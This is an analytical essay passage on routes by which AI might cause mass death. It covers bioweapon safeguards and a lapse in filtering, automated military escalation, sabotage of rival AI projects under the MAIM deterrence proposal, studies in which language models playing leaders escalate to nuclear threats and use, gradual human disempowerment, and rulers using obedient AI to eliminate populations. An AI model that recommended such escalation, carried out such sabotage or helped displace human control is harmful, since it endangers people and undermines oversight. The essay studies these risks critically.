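Developers try to control access to the models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations must apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable blocks a biology request, an older model answers instead. The new version blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than the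 last one, though Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

Such controls can fail because of an oversight. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were missing from those chats for 11 months. Developers also cannot reliably restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately.

Other defences work whichever model an attacker uses. New US rules on ordering synthetic DNA drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Stronger screening would help. In a 2023 study, nearly all suppliers filled disguised orders they should have stopped. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. ScholarPeer's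 *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a plan with nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but it mostly would not stop a state, which other governments would have to deter.

### From a terrible attack to extinction

Even a successful attack would probably leave many survivors. Suppose a million people are capable of an attack and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, so that the chance of a successful attack is about 1% each year. The earlier tournament figures for the chance that an engineered pandemic ends in extinction were 0.2% for superforecasters and 3.9% for experts. The yearly chance of extinction would then be about one in 50,000 using the superforecasters' figure, or one in 2,600 using the experts'.

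A defender of the access argument can reply that the danger would recur every year. Over a century, those chances add up to about 0.2% and 3.8%. Attackers who shared an ideology might also release several diseases at once. But the calculation assumes that defences do not improve for a hundred years, even after the first attacks. It also starts with a million capable people, and the trial gives no reason to think mid-2025 models could have produced anywhere near that many.

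## Wars fought and escalated by machines

States already have the weapons that terrorists would need AI to make, so an argument about war has to explain why AI would make governments more likely to use them, or less able to stop once they had started. In the scenario that Critch and Tsimerman call omnicide by states, automation makes wars easier to start and harder to end, though no leader sets out to kill everyone.

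### From a border incident to a world war

The scenario begins when robots take over much of mining, manufacturing and farming, and cheap solar power reduces the need to import energy. Countries then depend less on trade with one another, and each assumes that the others regard it as expendable too. Threats to cut off trade lose their force, so governments prepare for war instead, which frightens their neighbours into doing the same.

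Drones then replace soldiers. Governments promote them as a way to save lives and money, and drones outperform human pilots because they communicate instantly and aim more precisely. Millions of them guard disputed borders. People direct them remotely at first, but AI systems take over almost all control as they get better at coordinating huge fleets.

In one scenario, leaders who want to look tough in negotiations write their threats into the software that controls their weapons. If a neighbour crosses a certain line, the fleet attacks without waiting for an order. The counterattacks tend to be excessive, so each one crosses another line and provokes another response. Leaders find it difficult to reverse the process, and their voters see trying to do so as weakness. The machines keep fighting even as the people on both sides die out.

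Whether such an exchange fades or explodes depends on how many further attacks each attack provokes. If the average is *r*, then one incident leads after *k* rounds to a round of

*r*ᵏ

attacks. To take invented numbers, if *r* is 0.8, the exchange dies out after about five attacks in total. If *r* is 1.5, the twelfth round contains about 130. Machines that respond every ten minutes would get there in two hours, whereas governments that took a day over each response would have twelve days to negotiate. Speed is therefore most dangerous when the programmed responses are excessive to begin with.

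Automated escalation has already happened in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped turn a large sale into a crash in American share prices within minutes. Prices began to recover after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically paused trading in one key contract for five seconds, but rival armies have no equivalent institution that can pause both sides.

The earlier steps are more doubtful. Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914, so trade is at best a partial protection. Automation could also create new dependence, since much of the world relies on Taiwan for AI chips. Although drones make it easier to start fighting, they can also make it easier to stop. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss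 of an unmanned aircraft. An automated system would have called off the strike only if someone had programmed that exception in advance.

### False alarms

A leader who believes nuclear missiles are on their way may have less than half an hour to decide whether to launch. In 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more.

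AI could make such mistakes more likely by producing convincing false information. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions a "fog of war machine" that would hide a country's intentions or capabilities behind elaborate deceptions, but does not explain how it would fool a nuclear command. Fake videos might inflame the public, but a deception would probably also have to match the target's own satellite and radar data to trigger a launch.

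AI might also improve warning systems, though the benefit depends on how people respond. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a real attack on any given day, and the system always detects one but also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. An alarm then has only about a 1% chance of being real. If AI reduces false alarms to one day in 100,000, that chance rises to about 9%. Officers would then have more reason to believe each alarm, and the risk of launching by mistake would fall only if they became less than ten times as likely to act on one.

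### Fear of losing the deterrent

Nuclear deterrence works because the victim of an attack could still destroy the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how AI might take that ability away by revealing where submarines are hiding, locating mobile missile launchers, or helping build defences that intercept the few missiles that survive a first strike.

The attacker would need to be thorough. If a country has ten submarines, and an enemy has a 90% chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 35%. If the chance for each is 99%, the chance of destroying all ten is about 90%. However, a new sensor that revealed one submarine might reveal all of them, in which case the attempts would succeed or fail together.

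Before anyone achieved this breakthrough, a government that feared it might put its weapons on higher alert, let junior commanders launch them, or attack while it still could. This is the shift in power that Goldstein's bargaining model describes, with the added difficulty that neither side knows how large it will be. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that during very rapid AI progress people may not understand the strategic implications of the latest technology, let alone of what will arrive within a year. Leaders could then make serious errors while acting in ways that seemed reasonable.

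### Attacking a rival's AI project

A government might instead attack the data centres where a rival was building superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have reason to do so, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. They note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a large arsenal.

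They expect attacks to escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on a rival, then secretly corrupt the rival's training data or make its chips fail. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre or its power supply with cyberweapons, then with missiles. The last step would be to threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI. Putting a data centre deep underground would offer some protection, but building it could take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in.

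Hendrycks and colleagues want to use this vulnerability to keep the peace. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power would not bid for dominance because it expected its rivals to sabotage the project. They recommend that governments state which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections without revealing a company's secrets.

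Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), objects that rivals cannot observe each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost much less than its American competitors. Spies might also wrongly conclude that a stockpile of chips meant for ordinary cloud computing was part of a bid for superintelligence. A government that suspected a sudden breakthrough might attack without waiting for better information, and its rival, expecting this, might strike first.

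Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that giving up an AI project costs a country essentially the same as losing it to sabotage. A small calculation shows the force of this. Let *V* be the value of a successful project, *m* the chance that rivals destroy it, and *C* any further damage they do. Leaving aside the cost of the project itself, continuing is better than stopping if

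(1 − *m*)*V* > *mC*.

If sabotage destroys only the project, *C* is zero, and a country should continue as long as it has any chance of escaping attack. If rivals have a 90% chance of destroying the project, they must also do other damage worth at least a ninth of *V* to deter the country. A ninth of *V* is enormous for a project that promises world domination, and damage on that scale could easily start a war.

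Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country would also have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow the project down. They think MAIM could be useful even if it only steered a rival away from the riskiest methods, above all AI research that runs without human involvement. MIRI, in *Refining MAIM*, agrees that states would respond to a rival's project, but doubts that they could agree on clear limits, monitor them, or reliably stop progress through sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

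Their best reply is that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. So the critics have found serious faults in MAIM, but most of those faults are also reasons to fear the war it is meant to prevent. All of this assumes that governments will believe a rival is close to a decisive lead. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain such a lead, since the two seem to be only months apart.

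### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how AI behaves in a crisis by asking language models to play national leaders or their advisers. In an early experiment in 2024, Rivera and colleagues gave five models control of invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, although peaceful actions were more common. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

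In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and much longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

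Payne reports that 95% of the games reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes with smaller weapons. That figure may overstate how often models launched nuclear strikes, because it counts every action at or above that level, including threats of much larger strikes. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After nuclear-level actions, including threats, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time.

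All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. The rule occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell when it had. The rule affected 86% of the games.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A model that seems restrained in one test could therefore behave very differently in another. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

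*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, and it used single questions instead of games. It covered 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising and how the question described the threat. Eight models answered each of 9,514 prompts five times, for a total of 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They threatened to use them much more often, in 8% to 22% of responses depending on the model.

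The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models recommended nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference need not reflect bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. The language of the prompt can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which nine models advised a country with a nuclear monopoly. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

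Repetition explains part of the gap between the two larger studies. Payne's games involved about 31 choices each, counting both players. In Jensen and colleagues' test, the model that recommended using nuclear weapons most often did so 1.9% of the time. If each of 31 independent choices carried that risk, about 45% of games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest probably reflects differences in what the two studies counted and the pressure on Payne's models, which faced opponents who escalated and, in some prompts, warnings that an opportunity might not come again.

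Neither study gave people the same task, so neither shows what human leaders would have done. Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice format also left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Models playing fictional leaders may be imitating the strategists and novelists whose writing they were trained on. The experiments are good evidence that a language model's advice in a crisis can be aggressive and inconsistent, but they do not show that a government would follow it.

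### Keeping people in charge

Governments have strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. Leaders would lose power by handing over the decision, and they would gain nothing from an accidental war. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues find that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some form of this commitment.

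These commitments rule out the simplest case, in which software launches the missiles. They do not cover most of Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, which concerns drones and automated counterattacks, and they do not stop a leader from relying on a machine's account of what is happening, especially with only minutes to decide. Governments also have an incentive to break them. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave people less control.

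AI advisers might sometimes restrain leaders. In two of Payne's games, Claude identified the possibility that each side was mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack. It de-escalated in one game and escalated in the other.

Rapid automated escalation is the best-supported step in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, though the clearest example comes from markets, not armies. The claims about trade and the domestic burden of war are plausible but could turn out either way. The least supported step is the last one, from a large war to the death of almost everyone. It is not obvious why drones programmed to defend a border would cross an ocean and attack a neutral country, and they would need factories, power and spare parts to keep fighting after their owners were dead. A nuclear war could kill people far from the fighting, but RAND's assessment is that it would probably leave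 survivors.

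## When human labour loses its value

If AI could do every job more cheaply than a person, employers would have no reason to hire anyone, and governments could tax AI companies instead of wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people would then gradually lose their influence over the world, and perhaps eventually the means to stay alive. This could happen without a war or an attack, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

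Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think much of the benefit arises because these systems cannot run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a system without it. In their view, AI would remove the dependence and also weaken people's deliberate influence, since a strike achieves little when machines can do the work.

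The blogger thezvi notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that gradual disempowerment is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and might take just a few years.

### Why institutions look after people

Workers in the United States have received about 60% of GDP (the value of everything the country produces) for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. An office worker can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want the money, and has money because an employer wants the work. If AI did all of these jobs, the income would by default go to whoever owned the AI. Businesses would still make what their customers wanted, but a shrinking share of their sales would be to ordinary people.

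Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to replace workers with AI, even if their managers would rather not. A company can copy a trained AI for the price of the hardware, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay social security contributions for human workers and follow minimum-wage and safety laws, none of which apply to software. And if students and companies expect AI to take over a profession, they stop investing in the skills that profession needs, so AI takes over sooner.

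Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need helped people win schooling and the vote. Even a dictator has to avoid angering the police and the army too much, because they can refuse his orders or let somebody else overthrow him. If AI systems ran the government offices, watched the population and did the fighting, nobody would be in a position to refuse orders.

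A formula in Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, shows how little workers might come to matter as taxpayers. It comes from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. Let α be the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and let ε measure how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. The most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP, is then

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

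If ε is 1, the government can raise up to 39% of GDP from labour when capital receives 35% of income, but less than 5% when capital receives 95%.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas to organisms that need human hosts. An ideology that ruined its believers' communities tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could keep such an ideology going by passing it to one another. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting were then enough to get similar behaviour from some models made by other companies. This shows that a pattern can persist in AI systems without anyone planning it, although in this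 case people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating.

These systems can keep one another in check, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence also runs the other way. For decades tobacco companies used their money to sway governments and public opinion, and companies that had replaced their workers with AI could do the same.

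Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People would be comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but they would own a shrinking share of the world's wealth and have little say in what the economy produced. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet their basic needs in a world that looked wealthy. Only absolute disempowerment involves mass death. Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly end in extinction, but do not estimate how likely that is. In a 2024 essay that they quote, Critch, who co-wrote the taxonomy of omnicide, gives a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. In most of these cases, he expects the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

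### The comparison with oil

In *The intelligence curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil. A rentier state lives on income from an asset such as oil instead of taxes on its people's work. Many such states suffer from the resource curse, in which a country with valuable resources serves its people worse than countries without them do. One explanation is that a government with an oil field gains little by educating its citizens, because it doesn't need their taxes.

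Drago and Laine think AI could have the same effect everywhere. Once it replaces people in the work that matters to the economy and the army, states and companies lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. Parents may still prefer a human teacher, but that won't create teaching jobs if nobody has a reason to fund schools. AI might be worse than oil in one respect, because an oil state still needs engineers, officials and soldiers, and has some reason to prepare its people for the day the oil runs out.

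The Democratic Republic of Congo is weak evidence for the resource curse. About 73% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, despite the country's estimated $24 trillion in minerals. But most of those minerals are still in the ground, where they earn nothing, and Congo has also suffered decades of war. Comparing states that already live on similar amounts of oil money gives better evidence, and those states treat their people very differently from one another.

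### A hundred times as many workers

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how AI could reduce wages until a person could not live on them. He assumes that AGI can replace workers in every task, including physical ones, and uses a standard formula for a country's output. With illustrative exponents, it is

*Y* = *A* × *K*⁰·³⁵ × *L*⁰·⁶⁵.

*Y* is output, *L* is the amount of labour, *K* stands for capital and land together, and *A* is productivity, which rises as technology improves. In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one more worker adds to output. That amount is

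wage = 0.65 × *A* × (*K*/*L*)⁰·³⁵.

Now suppose that companies add 99 artificial workers for every human one, while capital, land and productivity stay the same. Labour rises a hundredfold, and the wage is divided by 100⁰·³⁵, or about 5, so it falls to about 20% of its old level. The wage falls because more workers share the same factories and fields, so each extra worker adds less to output.

Productivity would have to rise about fivefold to return the wage to its starting level. At 2% a year this would take about 80 years, and at 20% a year about nine. Whether wages fall or rise therefore depends on whether the technology that artificial workers help to invent raises wages faster than their growing numbers lower them.

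Whether a fall in wages to 20% is deadly depends on the worker's starting wage. Someone who earns five times the subsistence wage (the lowest pay on which a person can stay alive) would be left with just enough to survive. Someone who earns fifty times the subsistence wage would still have ten times as much as they need, and would fall to subsistence only if the amount of labour rose about 70,000-fold.

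Artificial workers can build factories, so capital would grow rather than stay fixed. If the exponent of 0.35 is split into 0.25 for capital and 0.10 for land, a hundredfold rise in both capital and labour lowers the wage only to 63% of its original level. For it to fall to 20%, both would have to rise ten-million-fold. Barnett accepts that wages might hold steady or rise for many years after AGI arrives, because AI would speed up both construction and research.

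He is more pessimistic about the long run because technology cannot improve forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must eventually slow, while land and energy remain scarce. Scarce farmland kept most people close to subsistence in the same way before the Industrial Revolution. But wages could not stay below subsistence for long then, because some workers starved and employers had to pay the rest more. AI would remove this floor, since an artificial worker needs only enough pay to cover its electricity and hardware.

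Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These are his own judgements rather than results of the formula, and they allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer to deal with people, and a period in which nobody trusts AI to manage or govern. He stresses that he is not predicting starvation. People could live on investments, welfare or charity, and he is broadly optimistic that they will, though he does not rule out their losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

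### From no wage to no food

The formula supports Barnett's caution, because output grows by far more than wages fall. When labour rises a hundredfold, output rises about twentyfold, while people's total wages fall from 65% to 13% of the old output. The owners of capital, land and AI receive almost twenty times the old output, so they could replace all the lost wages with less than 3% of their income.

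People have starved before because they could not afford the food that was available. In the Bengal famine of 1943, two to three million people died, although the economist Amartya Sen calculated that the food supply was only about 5% below its average over the previous five years. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice much faster than the wages of rural labourers. Sen also observed that famines don't happen in working democracies, where a government that let its voters starve would lose the next election. If he was right, losing wages would be much more dangerous for people who had also lost their political influence.

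Competition for land could make it harder for people to afford food. In the hundredfold example, the rent on a field rises about twentyfold while the wage falls to a fifth, so a day's pay rents only a hundredth as much land as before. A worker who now spends 1% of their pay on the land that grows their food would have to spend all of it. Better technology doesn't change the ratio of wages to rents, because a higher *A* raises both in the same proportion. It could still help by increasing the amount of food grown on each hectare, and an AI economy would probably be good at that.

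Critch and Tsimerman build their scenario of unintentional omnicide on this competition. Robots become popular as helpers and friends, many people come to see them as a slave race, and some countries give them legal rights. In 2030, fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to the people who created them. They soon produce and buy most of the world's goods, and people become a minority of both voters and customers. Landowners in one region after another find that solar panels and other infrastructure for machines earn more than crops. Pollution that harms only living things gets worse. Most of the remaining people die within a few years of the world giving up farming.

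The dates look early, but the argument depends much less on them than on the legal steps. Somebody has to buy the electricity from the panels, and most people can't, because they have no money. If robots can't own anything, the buyers must be companies and their human owners, who would have to value the machines' work enough to let other people starve for it. Among other remedies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI's ownership of assets, which would block this version of the scenario, but not one in which a few rich people buy the electricity.

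The scenario would also unfold more slowly than it sounds, because solar panels need relatively little land. A hectare of panels produces about 500 megawatt-hours a year, so all the electricity the world uses today, about 30,000 terawatt-hours, could come from about 60 million hectares, an area equal to roughly 4% of the world's cropland. Electricity use would have to rise more than 25-fold before panels needed as much land as all the world's crops, and their owners would probably cover deserts first. But if electricity use grew by 30% a year, it would reach that level in about 13 years.

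Scottish landlords made this sort of choice in the Highland Clearances of the 18th and 19th centuries, when they evicted tenant farmers because sheep paid better. Many of the tenants moved to the coast, to the cities or to North America. If AI displaced people everywhere at once, they would have nowhere comparable to go. Farmers who owned their land would be safer than tenants, because they could feed themselves without a wage and refuse to sell. Somebody could drive them out only by taxing the land at its new value, poisoning it or taking it by force.

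### Why comparative advantage is not enough

Economists often reply that comparative advantage will always leave people some work, even if AI is better at everything. Barnett agrees that there may always be jobs, but objects that comparative advantage puts no lower limit on what they pay. If an AI can do a day of somebody's work for ten cents, no employer has a financial reason to pay a person more than that, and ten cents won't buy a day's food.

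The reply is stronger while computer chips are scarce. Suppose the hardware that could do a clerk's work for a day could instead do medical research worth $500. Using it for clerical work then costs $500 in lost research, even if the electricity costs ten cents, and the clerk can still earn a good wage. As companies build more chips, they will run out of such valuable uses, and the price of a day of machine time will fall towards the cost of supplying it. Comparative advantage could therefore protect wages, but only while demand for machine time exceeds supply.

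### Living off capital

People who own enough property do not need a wage. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "replacement doctrine" whose supporters expect AI to take over some or most human work without causing anything like extinction. Even those who expect AI to do nearly all the work think people will still take part in the economy as owners and consumers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, makes a similar point about their economic argument. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Superhuman AI could also invest their money for them, provided it was not misaligned and did not sabotage them.

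The AI researcher Beren Millidge responds to hopes of this sort in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). He agrees that humanity could become a class of rentiers living off an economy run by AI, and thinks this is perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view. But he doesn't expect it to happen by default in a competitive economy, even if people own all the capital at the start and everything stays peaceful. He compares humanity to England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and power but lost much of its power to entrepreneurs who understood the new economy better.

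This could happen through compound growth. Suppose people who leave their money in ordinary investments own 99% of all capital and earn 5% a year, while the remaining 1% belongs to AI-run businesses that reinvest everything and grow by 20% a year. After about 34 years, each group owns half of all capital. The passive investors are also more than five times richer than when they started, so they can live at least as comfortably as before unless the price of land has risen faster than their wealth.

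So Millidge's analogy is much better evidence for relative disempowerment than for death. The aristocrats lost their dominance, but most of them did not go hungry, and their families could marry into the new industrial wealth or invest in it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, argues that a peaceful loss of power need not even be bad, because AI systems that deserve moral concern might inherit the future as human children do. But this argument assumes that people continue to live well after the handover, so it doesn't apply if the new owners want the land that people need for food.

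Capital also protects only the people who have it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself says that only a small fraction of people will own the assets that matter, and today the poorer half of humanity owns about 2% of the world's wealth. Everyone else would depend on the owners' generosity or on governments that could tax them. An earlier essay by Laine, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, mentions wealth growing roughly 70,000-fold before the rich could afford to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. That is about 16 doublings, which would take about eight years if wealth doubled every six months, but nearly four centuries if it grew 3% a year. Keeping people alive would cost far less than $500,000 each, so the owners' willingness to pay is more in doubt than their ability.

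### Welfare for people nobody needs

Rich countries already support many people who do not work. About half of Americans have no job, because they are children, retired, ill, studying or caring for someone. They live on family income, savings, pensions and public benefits. Some severely disabled people will never pay tax or serve in an army, and democratic governments still spend large sums on their care. This is good evidence that usefulness is not the only reason states look after people.

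Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these people have relatives and fellow voters whose work the state needs. They also warn that welfare would shift the problem instead of solving it. A government has to listen to taxpayers it depends on, but it can threaten to withhold food from citizens who depend on it to eat. Taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would therefore protect people only as long as they could keep the government on their side.

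Irwin and colleagues want legislatures to pass taxes on AI before that influence disappears. They propose a token tax, a percentage surcharge on the price of text or other output that customers buy from a model. Each government would tax the AI used in its country, so countries without AI companies would get a share, and companies could not avoid the tax by moving their profits to a tax haven. However, the proposal is for a period when people still do most of the consuming. It would raise much less if AI companies sold mainly to one another, because it exempts sales between businesses.

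Oil states show how differently governments can behave when they don't need their people's taxes. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each earned a little more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, while a small circle around the president kept most of the money. The figures for Oman are hard to reconcile with Irwin and colleagues' claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

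Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine accept that this explains Oman and most of the Gulf monarchies, but doubt that the same thing would happen with AI, because a government with AI surveillance and armed drones would have less reason to fear a revolt. They put more hope in countries like Norway, which saved its oil money in a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. This suggests that a country's institutions at the time AI arrives could matter more than the size of its AI industry.

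The worst cases also fall well short of depopulation. Even in Equatorial Guinea, child mortality more than halved and the population grew. The comparison with oil states is therefore decent evidence that rulers who do not need their people may neglect them, but it gives little reason to think most of those people would die. Its main weakness is that every oil state has still needed some people to pump the oil and guard its rulers. No government has yet ruled a population it had no use for at all, and one that did might kill people rather than just neglect them.

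### Whether people would let it happen

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks the argument's main defect is its assumption that people will put up with losing their jobs, their influence and finally their food. His paper, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines Kulveit and colleagues together with a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that every feedback loop in both accounts makes matters worse, with people losing political power as they lose economic power, then losing more economic power as a result, and nothing counteracting the decline.

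Jedlička expects people to resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt the data companies use to train it, and American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on how AI is used. This time many of the displaced workers would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Other people might defend AI because their income depends on it or because they are attached to an AI companion. He therefore expects open and possibly violent conflict between AI's supporters and opponents rather than a smooth decline.

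Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they believe is coming. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of AGI could transform politics before anyone builds it. He calls such a break a "social singularity" and thinks it could slow AI down or prevent AGI altogether. If so, warnings about disempowerment might help to prevent it.

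His last major objection is to the claim that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has strong labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over its economy, and the United States regulates AI lightly. He expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results in each. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They worry that countries that protect their people's role will fall behind those that don't, so the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence.

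Jedlička makes a smooth and uniform decline look unlikely, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any upheaval. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect failure when they argue that AI-equipped security forces could predict and stop unrest. Jedlička rightly objects that they treat conflict only in passing, but he doesn't rebut this claim.

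*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses a simulation to try to estimate how long people would have before losing control to AI for good. The simulated governments keep reacting to visible crises, lose the experts who plan ahead, and hand more decisions to AI. People's ability to take back control falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments adopt standard safeguards. These dates follow from equations that assume lost expertise leads to further losses, so they are not evidence that real governments behave this way.

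The timing of resistance probably matters more than its strength. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023 because the studios could not yet make films without writers. A strike by people whose work no longer has any value would cost employers nothing, and a fully automated army would have no soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. People who want a guaranteed income, a share in the ownership of AI or limits on automated policing therefore have much more bargaining power before wages collapse than they would afterwards.

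## When rulers no longer need human allies

A government that no longer needed its people might neglect them, but it would need a further reason to kill them. *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk* (YonatanK, 2025) offered money to anyone who would seriously discuss one such reason. YonatanK, a software developer, fears that a few people with obedient AI will kill almost everyone else, and calls this outcome "populectomy".

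Until now, anyone who wanted to kill large numbers of people has needed many helpers to carry weapons, drive trains or guard prisoners. Those helpers have reason to worry that their leader might kill them next. According to the argument, this made cooperation a better choice than elimination even for ruthless people, which made large societies possible. Obedient machines would remove the need for helpers. They would also do the victims' jobs, so a ruler would lose little by killing most of the population.

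YonatanK doesn't think this requires AGI. The killing is the hard part, and a limited AI under human direction might be just good enough to do it. If the killers used a disease, AI could provide them with a vaccine. Afterward, the survivors could manage without advanced machines, because the Earth supports small populations well. Once the killers had reduced humanity to the size they wanted, they would have no competitors, so they could stop developing AI before it became dangerous to them.

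### An AI that does as it is told

The AI in this argument does what its users want, so better ways of making AI follow instructions would only make it a more dependable weapon. YonatanK compares solving alignment to the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. The test went as intended, and three weeks later the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

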